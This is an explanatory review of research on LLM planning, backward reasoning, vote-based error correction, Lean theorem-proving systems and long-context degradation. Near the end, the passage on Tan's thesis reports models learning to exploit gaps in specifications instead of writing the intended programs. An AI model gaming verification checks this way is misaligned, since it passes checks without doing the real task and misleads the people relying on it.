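GPT-4o did worse working backward in every setting, and much worse on directed graphs. Ren and colleagues calculated how many steps a breadth-first search would need in each direction, and GPT-4o did better in either direction when that number was lower. A *bottleneck* near the goal, where only a few routes lead in, therefore made working backward easier for it, but the difficulty of the problems from that end didn't explain its general disadvantage. Ren and colleagues suggest that this disadvantage comes from generating text left to right and from the training data, but they didn't test either explanation.

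The disadvantage nearly disappeared when the last action was easy to recognise. In the second array setting, "repeat" doubles the length of a list and "cut" halves it. If the target is 1, 0, 3, 1, 0, 3 and the starting list has three numbers, the plan must include "repeat", which is easy to undo. Shifting, reversing and swapping leave the length unchanged, so it is harder to tell from the target how to reach it.

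### Turning the problem around

In the *flipped* condition, GPT-4o swapped the start and the goal, solved the new problem forward, and then converted the plan back. Suppose block A is on the table and the goal is to have it on block B. The flipped problem starts with A on B and ends with A on the table, so the plan is to lift A off B and put it on the table. The model then reverses the order of these steps and replaces each with its opposite, which gives a plan to pick A up from the table and put it on B.

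Flipping the problem, so that the original goal becomes the start, lets the model search from that goal while writing the plan in the usual direction. The search can then take advantage of a bottleneck near the goal. On directed graphs with 12 points, flipping raised the success rate of backward planning from 29.0% to 67.0%, slightly above the rate for planning forward. Flipping alone therefore avoided the disadvantage of planning backward, but it usually did no better than planning forward.

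Combining forward and flipped attempts did better than forward attempts alone in every setting, by 0.5 to 17.5 percentage points. One reason is that some problems are easier to solve from the start and others from the goal. Another is that the two versions lead to different mistakes. In one Blocksworld problem, GPT-4o kept trying to move a block before unstacking it, even when the researchers added randomness to its output. The flipped version produced a plan that avoided this error.

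This benefit depends on having several attempts. With one attempt in Blocksworld, the combination did slightly worse than forward planning. Every method had the same maximum number of attempts, but the comparison wasn't fully equal because flipping requires extra text to rewrite the problem and convert the plan.

The model also has to identify a good plan among its candidates. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled all its own Blocksworld plans as correct, so its success rate was close to zero. Newer models made this error less often.

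Flipping requires every action to have an inverse. If an action takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*, another must take it from *s′* back to *s*. Baking a cake has no inverse, because no action turns the cake back into batter. A planner can sometimes invent an inverse just for the search. With one-way connections, for example, the model reverses every arrow on the map before it looks for a path. But an invented inverse must also specify the earlier state, which isn't always possible. After a bin is emptied, for instance, its earlier contents can't be determined from the empty bin.

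Flipping a problem can also introduce errors or make the problem harder. With directed graphs, GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when reversing and ordering the connections, which probably explains why flipping did worse than forward planning in the setting with more connections. In Blocksworld, the starting state gives the position of every block, but the goal may specify only that the red block must be on the orange one. To flip the problem, the model has to make up positions for the other blocks, and a plan that connects two complete states can be harder to find.

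The researchers also let GPT-4o choose the direction, with a single attempt per problem. On undirected graphs, it chose the easier direction 78.5% of the time and solved 87.5% of the problems, more than with either fixed direction. On directed graphs, it chose the easier direction only 60.5% of the time, and letting it choose didn't help. Letting it choose didn't help in Blocksworld or array transformation either, where neither direction was clearly easier.

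### Training models to reason in reverse

Later researchers have tried to train models to reason backward instead of prompting them to. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to turn mathematics problems into three kinds of backward question. The first swaps something known with something unknown, the second gives an intermediate result and asks what must have been true to produce it, and the third asks for the error in a flawed solution. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote solutions that work back from the final state. The researchers trained four smaller reasoning models on a mix of these and forward solutions, then used reinforcement learning to teach the models when to use each direction.

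The largest model was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 93.6% to 94.8% on the harder MATH-500. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, it stayed at 66.7%. On 300 backward questions made for the study, it rose from 90.3% to 93.0%. Its answers became much shorter, with the average on MATH-500 falling from 4,621 tokens to 2,795.

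The change in length may have little to do with direction, because reinforcement learning rewarded shorter correct answers whether the model reasoned forward or backward. A correct answer of length *L* received a reward of cos(π*L* / 2*L*max), where *L*max is the maximum length allowed. The reward was almost 1 for a very short correct answer, about 0.71 for one half the maximum length, and 0 for one at the maximum.

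Most of the accuracy gain for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also came during reinforcement learning. Its score on MATH-500 was just under 90% before training, 88.6% after it learned from the written solutions and 92.0% after reinforcement learning. Imitating backward solutions may have prepared the model for this last stage, but the scores don't show how much it contributed.

The trained 14-billion-parameter model learned to vary its approach. It labelled 12% of its solutions as backward on GSM8K, 30% on MATH-500 and 79% on the backward questions. The researchers also picked out existing test problems that seemed easier to solve backward. On the AIME problems in this group, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 66.7%, but these scores are consistent with a set of only 12 problems, where the gain would be one more correct answer.

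A model can also learn to reason towards a later milestone without deriving it by working backward. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair*, start with a draft solution that contains an error. They keep the correct part before the error, find a later statement in the draft that a program can verify, and train a model to write the missing steps between them. A language model can use only text earlier in its context, so they place the later statement before the gap. This repairs part of a solution without rewriting the rest, and it reduced tokens per problem by 31.2%. But the method relies on the draft containing a useful milestone after the error.

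### Planners that link actions to goals

In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work backward from unmet goals, much as a classical regression planner does. The model records each dependency as a *causal link* consisting of the action that produces a condition, the condition, and the action or goal that requires it.

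To put A on B, for instance, the hand must hold A, so the model links "pick up A" to "put A on B" through the condition "hand holds A". These links help detect conflicts such as the one in Sussman's problem. If another action would make the condition false between the two linked actions, it has to come before the first or after the second.

The researchers tested the system on 480 problems from eight standard planning domains. Their base model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 32.9% with chain of thought and 76.3% after training on plans alone. The full system solved 90.8%, slightly more than the 89.4% solved by Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model without special training. The full system's advantage over training on plans alone was greatest on problems whose reference plans had more than about 80 actions. It solved 82.5% of these, while the model trained on plans alone solved 56.9%.

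Much of this came from repairing plans rather than building them backward. In the full system, a program locates an error and a second trained model corrects it, for up to three rounds. Without these rounds, the system solved 81.7% of the problems. Also removing the causal links lowered that only to 79.4%.

The average effect was small, but it varied widely between domains. Without repairs, the causal links raised the success rate from 63.3% to 95.0% in Satellite, where satellites take a series of images, and from 38.3% to 75.0% in Blocksworld. But they lowered it from 81.7% to 61.7% in Miconic, where a lift carries passengers between floors, and from 80.0% to 61.7% in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. Keeping track of dependencies is especially useful in Blocksworld because many actions there undo each other's effects. In a lift or delivery problem, a planner can often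 handle passengers or packages one at a time, and writing out all the links may just add opportunities for error.

None of these 2026 studies shows whether current reasoning models still have the backward disadvantage that GPT-4o had. To find out, researchers would have to give a newer model the same problems in both directions without special training, as Ren and colleagues did. Qwen3-14B's score of 90.3% on backward questions before training is encouraging, but a model can solve many such questions forward. If a question gives the total price of some pens and asks for the price of one, the model can write an equation and solve it. Reasoning models may also try several directions in their chain of thought before they write a plan, so an instruction to answer backward might affect them less.

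### Planning inside the network

A language model might also work backward without writing out the steps. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a model plans in this way. It must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to produce that word (*forward planning*). The same representation must cause it to write earlier text that prepares for the word (*backward planning*).

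For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. If a representation of "accountant" makes it choose "an", both conditions for planning hold. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, the model may represent "Austin" early, but it doesn't need that representation to write "is". Being able to read a future word from a network's activity therefore isn't enough to show that the network plans.

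Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose correctly between "a" and "an". All of them were usually right when the answer was "a", the more common article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always chose "a". In a similar test, some smaller models could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that result to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

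The researchers used *transcoders*, additional networks that break a model's activity down into *features*, most of which represent a single recognisable concept. They then changed the features connected with the planned word. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". In cases where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made it much better at choosing "an", while multiplying randomly chosen features did not. Neither change had much effect on "a", which a model can choose by default.

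They also checked whether the "accountant" feature favoured the word "an" directly. When they amplified the planning features but held all other features constant, the effect was much weaker. The "accountant" feature therefore seems to work partly through other features that control the choice of article. This is good evidence of backward planning, but only over one step, from a noun to the word just before it.

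Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Hanna and Ameisen recount that the model represented "rabbit" before it wrote a second line ending in that word. When the researchers changed this representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed, which meets both conditions.

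The Qwen3 models did less well. The largest wrote a proper rhyme for about 60% of 985 opening lines. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and amplified those for another. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features affected a word several steps later.

But the earlier words in the altered second line didn't make the new rhyme more likely. The researchers removed the final word from both the original and altered lines, then had the model complete each one while still promoting the new sound. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both. The models seem to start the second line with little planning for how it will end, and to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end of the second.

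Hanna and Ameisen did find some planning over short phrases. In a minority of couplets, the largest model had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features during ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase that led up to the word, such as "in the night". Larger models did this more often.

Backward planning may be rare because of how models learn. During most of their training, they predict the next word of an existing text and then receive the correct word, whatever they predicted. A model that fails to plan for "accountant" still receives the "an" from the text and can use it to predict the noun. Reinforcement learning might create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own words.

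A network can learn backward chaining over several steps if this makes its training task easier. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a small network of the same general type as a language model to find paths through trees. The network received a shuffled list of connections and had to write the path from the root to a goal. Working forward requires choosing a branch at every fork, but working backward requires no choices because each point has only one parent. The network learned to start at the goal and move up the tree from one layer of the network to the next. For longer paths, it also worked out several sections in parallel and joined them. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing parts of the network's internal activity with activity from other trees and checking whether its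 answers changed as they had predicted.

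## Checking each subtask before the next one

Splitting a task doesn't by itself stop errors from compounding. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all s steps succeed with probability p^s. Ten subtasks of ten steps each succeed with probability (p^10)^10 = p^100, the same as one task of a hundred steps. With a 1% error rate per step, that is the 37% calculated earlier. Splitting can also change p, for instance because language models tend to make more errors as their context grows, but the success probabilities of the steps still multiply.

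Splitting a task lets the solver check its work between parts. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each with a 1% chance of error. If a check finds a mistake, the solver redoes every step since the previous check. The table shows how many steps the solver carries out on average before it finishes.

| Steps between checks | Average steps carried out |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (one check at the end) | 23 million |
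| 100 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 1,010 |

These figures are based on the assumption that the checks use no resources and catch every mistake. Most tasks have no such check, so developers use substitutes, such as asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models that write out the whole solution at once can usually handle five or six discs, which take 31 or 63 moves, but fail with more. A model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of solving 20 discs without a mistake.

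MAKER calls the model separately for each move, giving it the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disc, the model must move that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise it must make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. With two discs, for example, the small disc goes to the second peg, the large one goes to the third, and the small one joins it there. The model replies with one move and the resulting position. The program passes these to the next call without any of the earlier reasoning.

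Before it accepts a move, the program asks for it several times and counts each reply as a vote. An answer wins when it is k votes ahead of every other answer. With k = 3, three matching replies are enough. If one of the first three is wrong, the correct answer needs at least two more votes, for a score of 4–1. The program throws away any reply longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, and asks again.

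### How the votes add up

Suppose every wrong reply gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. If the correct answer wins, it has k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping the correct and wrong replies gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and that sequence is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. The correct answer therefore wins a single vote with probability

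1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and wins all s votes with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With k = 1, there is effectively no vote and the second formula reduces to p^s. With p = 0.9 and k = 3, voting reduces the error rate per move from 1 in 10 to 1 in 730. That is still far too high for a million moves, but a larger lead or a more accurate model lowers it enough. The table gives the probability of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

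| Accuracy of one reply | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | almost 0 | 34% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 98% |

When each call has a probability p = 0.99 of being correct, raising the required lead k by one vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the system can complete a task about 99 times as long with the same reliability. The necessary lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each move takes about k/(2p − 1) calls, or 4.1 when p = 0.99 and k = 4.

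Voting costs much more if each call makes several moves. If each move is correct with probability p, a reply with m moves is entirely correct with probability p^m, and two replies match only if all their moves match. Under the assumptions of Meyerson and colleagues, the cost for a given k is proportional to 1/p^(m − 1). With a 1% error rate, making 100 moves per call costs 2.7 times as much as making one, and making 1,000 costs about 23,000 times as much. Most of these long replies contain an error, and voting on whole replies discards their correct moves.

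### When voting works

For the full run, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI. In their tests, some small models were about as accurate on single moves as more advanced reasoning models, and GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest expected cost of the proprietary models. With k = 3, MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but not ones that the model makes nearly every time. If only 40% of replies are correct and the rest agree on one wrong answer, voting with k = 3 lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%. Errors in different replies also have to be nearly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 positions, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same position wrong twice. In the full run, however, a few positions caused repeated errors, and move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the sample replies that were wrong, the model had read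 one peg upside down and proposed an illegal move. Two of these replies proposed the same move but gave different resulting positions, so the program counted them as separate answers.

Discarding long replies, together with the formatting rule, reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Short replies had an error rate of around 1 in 1,000, while those over about 700 tokens had one of around 1 in 10. Long replies were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate. In one long reply, the model treated a disc as movable even though another was on top of it. It therefore counted three legal moves when according to the instructions there was only one, and it repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

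The Tower of Hanoi is unusually well suited to this method. The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, and every step had exactly one correct answer, so a program could compare replies character by character. Writing a report or designing software, by contrast, allows many reasonable next steps, and two good replies will rarely match. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan, not find one.

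They also tried a more general version on multiplication, where the model had to find the split itself. One group of agents proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and another group voted on the proposals. The system repeated this for each part, up to a fixed depth, and agents also voted on the solutions. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved all the tested problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, more than a single agent did. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of splitting from that of the extra calls, and multiplication has one right answer and well-known methods.

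### Proofs with gaps

In formal mathematics, a program can check a subtask exactly. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, so a user can write an outline with gaps and have the checker confirm that filling them would prove the theorem. Each gap becomes a *lemma*, a smaller statement to prove separately.

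Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, give an example based on a competition problem. If n is a positive whole number and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is also a whole number, n must be 42. Their system split the proof into these main lemmas:

- The sum equals (41n + 42)/(42n).
- Because the sum is a whole number, 42n divides 41n + 42.
- If 41n + 42 = k × 42n for some whole number k, then k is 1.

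It follows that 41n + 42 = 42n, so n is 42. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a much larger model trained to write Lean proofs, had failed on this problem in more than 8,000 attempts.

Hilbert combines a general language model, which plans, with a smaller one that specialises in Lean proofs, the *prover*. It works as follows:

1. The prover tries to prove the whole theorem four times. If one proof passes the checker, the system stops.
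2. Otherwise, the general model looks up relevant theorems, writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a Lean outline with gaps.
3. The general model states each gap as a lemma. Lean checks that the lemmas together would prove the theorem, before the system has tried to prove any of them.
4. The prover tries each lemma four times. If it fails, the general model judges whether the lemma is true, and revises the outline if not. If the lemma seems true, the general model tries to write a short proof.
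5. If that also fails, the system splits the lemma in the same way, down to a maximum depth of five levels.
6. Once it has proved every lemma, it joins the proofs together.

This is backward chaining in which the system has to invent the intermediate statements. Lean checks that the lemmas imply the theorem and that each lemma's proof is correct. A wrong proof can't pass to the next stage, so errors don't multiply as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. The system can still fail by proposing a lemma that is false, or one that is true but no easier to prove than the theorem. Lean can't detect either problem in advance, so Hilbert uses a language model to judge doubtful lemmas.

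### How much the splitting contributes

Varambally and colleagues tested Hilbert on 244 problems from miniF2F, a collection of high-school competition mathematics. The prover in the table is Goedel-Prover-V2, which has 32 billion parameters.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Prover alone, 4 attempts | 74.6% |
| Prover alone, 8,192 attempts | 92.2% |
| Hilbert, planning by gpt-oss-120b | 90.8% |
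| Hilbert, planning by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.7% |
| Hilbert, planning by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% |

Hilbert's gain over the prover is seven percentage points when the prover gets 8,192 attempts. The researchers instead compare Hilbert with the prover's result after four attempts, which gives a gain of almost 25 points. The 8,192-attempt baseline is fairer, because the best version of Hilbert averaged more than 900 calls to its two models on problems that needed splitting. Even this comparison isn't equal, because Hilbert also has Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematical knowledge. But Gemini alone can't account for the result, since it solved only 49.1% of the problems when it wrote Lean proofs directly, even with 16,384 attempts.

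Most of the benefit came from the first levels of splitting. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Hilbert solved 98.4% of the problems with a maximum depth of two and 98.7% with a maximum depth of three.

The quality of the outline matters even more on PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from an undergraduate competition. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, Hilbert solved 70.0%, or 55.9% when it had only one run per problem. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it solved 13.3%, about the same as Goedel-Prover-V2 without Hilbert on a slightly smaller version of the set. In 87% of the failures with gpt-oss-120b, Hilbert couldn't produce a valid outline. That was the cause of only 27% of the failures with Gemini, where the most common problem was proving the lemmas. A weak planner can therefore cancel out the advantage of splitting a problem, even when the checks are perfect.

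DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to split theorems into subgoals during training, so it can produce a structured proof without a separate planner. According to Varambally and colleagues, the largest version solved 88.9% of the miniF2F problems with 8,192 attempts. A version with 7 billion parameters solved 82.0% when it wrote a chain of thought first and 75.0% when it didn't. These scores don't show how much the subgoal training contributed. But Hilbert solved 98.4% when it used the small version without a chain of thought as its prover, so an external planner still helped.

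### Stronger models and reusable lemmas

In *DreamProver*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several models alone and as part of Hilbert on 303 problems about inequalities, number theory and combinatorics. They limited Hilbert to two levels of splitting. The totals below combine the six test sets.

| General model | Alone, 32 attempts | In Hilbert |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 107 |
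| GPT-5.3-Codex | 83 | 122 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 116 | 136 |

Hilbert's advantage shrinks as the general model improves, from 91 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 20 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On two of the three sets of inequalities, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems alone than in Hilbert. Much of the gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably comes from Goedel-Prover-V2, which Hilbert adds and which solved 90 of the problems alone, rather than from splitting the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be able to find a proof but not write it in correct Lean code.

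DreamProver addresses another weakness of Hilbert, which generates new lemmas for every theorem and then discards them. DreamProver first works through about 100 training problems from a field. It groups the intermediate statements that arise, uses a language model to generalize them, and keeps a library of fewer than 100 proven lemmas. For a new problem, it tries a direct proof with the library and then, if necessary, splits the problem into subproblems, without splitting those further. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it solved 167 of the 303 problems, compared with Hilbert's 122, and used about half as many output tokens per problem.

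The gain came from the lemmas. DreamProver solved 104 of the 154 inequality problems with its lemma library and 55 without it. GPT-5.3-Codex alone solved 56 in 32 attempts. The budgets differed, but one level of splitting seems to have added little until the system had useful lemmas to aim for. Similarly, the Logic Theorist could prove Theorem 2.12 only when it already had suitable earlier theorems.

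### Splitting only where a proof fails

Hilbert discards a failed proof before it writes an outline, even if most of the proof was right. *MechMath*, by Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026), keeps the correct parts. The system writes a proof in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and corrects errors over several rounds. If the proof still fails, the system replaces the faulty parts with gaps and treats each gap as a new theorem.

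One mistake in a Lean proof can cause many error messages in later lines that are fine. The program therefore replaces only the innermost error with a gap, runs the checker again, and repeats until the proof passes except for the gaps. A model then judges whether the statement left to prove at each gap is true. If the original approach was wrong, one of these statements may be false, and splitting it further would not help.

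With Gemini 3.1 Pro in every role, MechMath solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, at an average cost of $18.50 per solved problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved none of them in 32 attempts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because MechMath also made many more model calls and could use Lean's error messages. The amount of splitting varied, with finished proofs containing between 1 and 45 lemmas. A system that tries the whole proof first can avoid splitting easy problems.

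### Proving that programs are correct

Lean can also check proofs about software, such as a proof that a sorting program always returns its input in order. Models have seen fewer of these proofs than mathematical ones, and each program introduces its own functions. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to split theorems about programs into lemmas and prove them. They tested different combinations of models on Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks.

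| Splits the theorem | Writes the proofs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Trained model | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Trained model | 59.2% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 68.8% |

With the same proof writer, splitting problems into subtasks raised the success rate from 19.6% to 54.4%, but the split version also used a stronger model to plan and a larger search budget. When gpt-oss-120b did everything, splitting raised its success rate from 20.1% to 44.9%, so it helped on these tasks even with a weaker planner. The budgets were still unequal in that test. However, systems that wrote whole proofs stopped improving much as they made more attempts, which suggests that extra computation alone wouldn't have closed the gap, at least within the budgets tested.

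The system filters its splits before it tries to prove the lemmas. Lean must confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem, and another program tests each lemma on random inputs. A list with one item, for example, disproves the lemma that every list is empty. Across three test sets, Lean rejected 45% to 59% of the proposed splits, and 32% to 46% of runs contained at least one lemma that the random tests disproved. Without these checks, the system would have used much of its budget on splits that could never produce a proof.

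A split can be valid and still leave the problem as hard as before. The researchers therefore count the logical and programming operations in each statement and reward splits that produce smaller lemmas. If d(G) is the size of the original theorem and D is a combined size for the lemmas, close to that of the largest one, the score is

1 − D/d(G)

with a minimum of 0. In one example, a theorem of size 18 splits into lemmas of sizes 7 and 8, so the score is at most 1 − 8/18 = 0.56. Counting operations ignores their meaning, and a short statement can be very hard to prove, but the measure worked well on Verina. When the researchers compared solved tasks with unsolved ones, the solved task had the better score about 90% of the time.

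Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used GPT-5.3-Codex for every method, which makes it easier to see what splitting tasks adds. It tested the methods on 26 tasks left unsolved after a first run.

| Method | Solved | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, up to five repairs | 12 | 159 |
| One level of splitting, little repair | 7 | 4,204 |
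| One level of splitting, with repair | 14 | 4,945 |
| Repeated splitting, little effective repair | 11 | 5,962 |
| Repeated splitting, larger budget | 15 | 8,775 |
| Repeated splitting, repair and progress checks | 17 | 5,104 |
| Repeated splitting with a separate reviser | 18 | 3,231 |

Splitting with little repair did worse than repairing a whole proof, although it used 26 times as many calls. Adding repair to one level of splitting doubled the number of solved tasks. The best system solved six more tasks than direct repair, but it made 20 times as many calls and reportedly cost about $133 instead of $19. Tan didn't give direct repair the larger budget, so some of those six tasks might have been solvable without splitting. With only 26 tasks, small differences between the versions could also be due to chance.

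Splitting the theorem helped on one task, in which the program joins two lists and the proof must show that the result contains everything in the right order. Direct repair failed, but the best system proved separately that the result has the right length, that the first part matches the first list, and that the rest matches the second. On another task, the system wrote a definition with missing parentheses. Lean rejected the file before there was anything to prove, so splitting the theorem couldn't help.

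The advantage also disappeared on 30 harder tasks from a real cryptography library. Direct repair solved three, or five with access to tools for searching and inspecting Lean code. The splitting system had solved two in a run that wasn't yet complete. Tan reports that the splitting system often used its budget on splits that produced no useful intermediate result.

Lean's checks guarantee only that the formal statement has been proved. If the statement leaves out part of what a program should do, a useless program can pass. Tan ran into this problem when training models with Dafny, another language for verified software. The share of programs that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some models had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications instead of writing the intended programs. A lemma-based system can't correct this error, because every part of its proof is meant to establish the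 same flawed statement.

### Mathematics in late 2026

Most of the largest set of results from late 2026 came without an imposed split into subtasks. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

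Even with a single prompt, the model may have divided each problem itself, setting lemmas in its chain of thought, testing them and abandoning some. The results show that a strong model can solve hard problems without a person or an outside program dividing the work, but not whether a system like Hilbert would have solved any of the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model reported no progress.

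Google DeepMind instead used a team of agents on one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts how often certain algebraic structures called class groups occur. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) reports that the agents used an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems. The proof shows that a team of agents can contribute to research-level mathematics, but Pagano may have supplied some of the important subgoals, and there is no comparable attempt by a single agent. OpenAI and DeepMind also used different models on different problems, so their results can't settle whether dividing the work from outside still helps the strongest models.

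## Long contexts and the cost of handing work over

When one agent does a long task alone, old text and mistakes build up in its context. Handing part of the task to an agent with a fresh context avoids this, but the handoff may leave out something the new agent needs. Splitting the task helps if the buildup would do more harm than the missing information.

### How accuracy falls over a long run

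*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured the first loss with a task that needs no planning. The model has a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn the researchers name one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result without writing out any reasoning. Most of the models tested got the first turn right almost every time, but by the fifteenth turn even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

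Compounding alone doesn't explain this, because accuracy on individual turns also fell. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record contained only correct answers, the models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the longer context did some harm by itself. The more wrong answers the record contained, the lower the accuracy. The researchers call this effect of earlier mistakes *self-conditioning*, in which a model trained to continue text also tends to continue a pattern of mistakes.

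Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their earlier answers were all correct, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to those answers. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards them for solving the task, or because their earlier reasoning drops out of the context and they work out each turn afresh. Showing only the most recent turns also helped one model without such training. That works in this task because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

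The researchers also read the records of agents that failed on more realistic tasks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated housework), though whether a step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of judgement. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a case of this in small models. After a tool call failed, the models' next output was exactly the same call 19% of the time, although they would never have chosen that call before the attempt. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context, and the error message did little to counter it.

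Models that reason at length can still do worse when the context is long. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve several unrelated competition problems in one response and scored only the last. All five open models, which were reasoning models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse when other problems came first. In three of them, the researchers measured attention, the weight a network gives to each earlier token. While the models worked on the last problem, their middle and late layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus held up better. The token limit may explain some of the decline, because the researchers counted responses that reached 128,000 tokens as wrong.

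Long contexts affect some parts of a task more than others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separately scored three abilities over the same long runs: recognising a record that had appeared before, keeping a running count, and processing the current record. Only recognition became less reliable as the runs grew longer. But adding extra text to the context disrupted the count far more than the processing of the current record.

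Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that success falls on longer tasks because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. The study tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks such as keeping track of account balances. When Mittal shortened the context but kept the same number of operations, success fell faster as tasks got longer. When the models received all the operations in a single turn, success started lower but fell about as fast as usual. These results are a reason not to simply delete old text, but they don't show that long contexts are harmless. The shortened context also lacked much of the model's earlier work, and losing that information may have caused the steeper decline.

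### Why a summary can't add information

Tran and Kiela turn that price into a general argument against splitting. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything in a single agent's context, and M a message written from C for another agent. M can't contain anything about Y that C doesn't. In symbols,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. This is the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory. Suppose the context gives the birthplaces of four people and the summary keeps three. If the answer turns on the fourth, no later agent can recover it from the summary. At best, the summary keeps everything relevant and the two sides are equal.

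The lowest possible error rate for an agent with the full context is also no higher than for an agent with only the summary, because the first agent could always write the summary itself and answer from that.

However, the conclusion that a single agent is at least as good assumes that it makes perfect use of its context and reaches its lowest possible error rate, which real models don't do. A model may overlook a fact in a hundred pages but find it in a one-page summary. A summary can therefore help if it contains more than the model can get out of the full context, but the theorem doesn't cover whether it does. The theorem also doesn't apply to workers that add new information, for instance by searching the web, because their messages no longer come from C alone.

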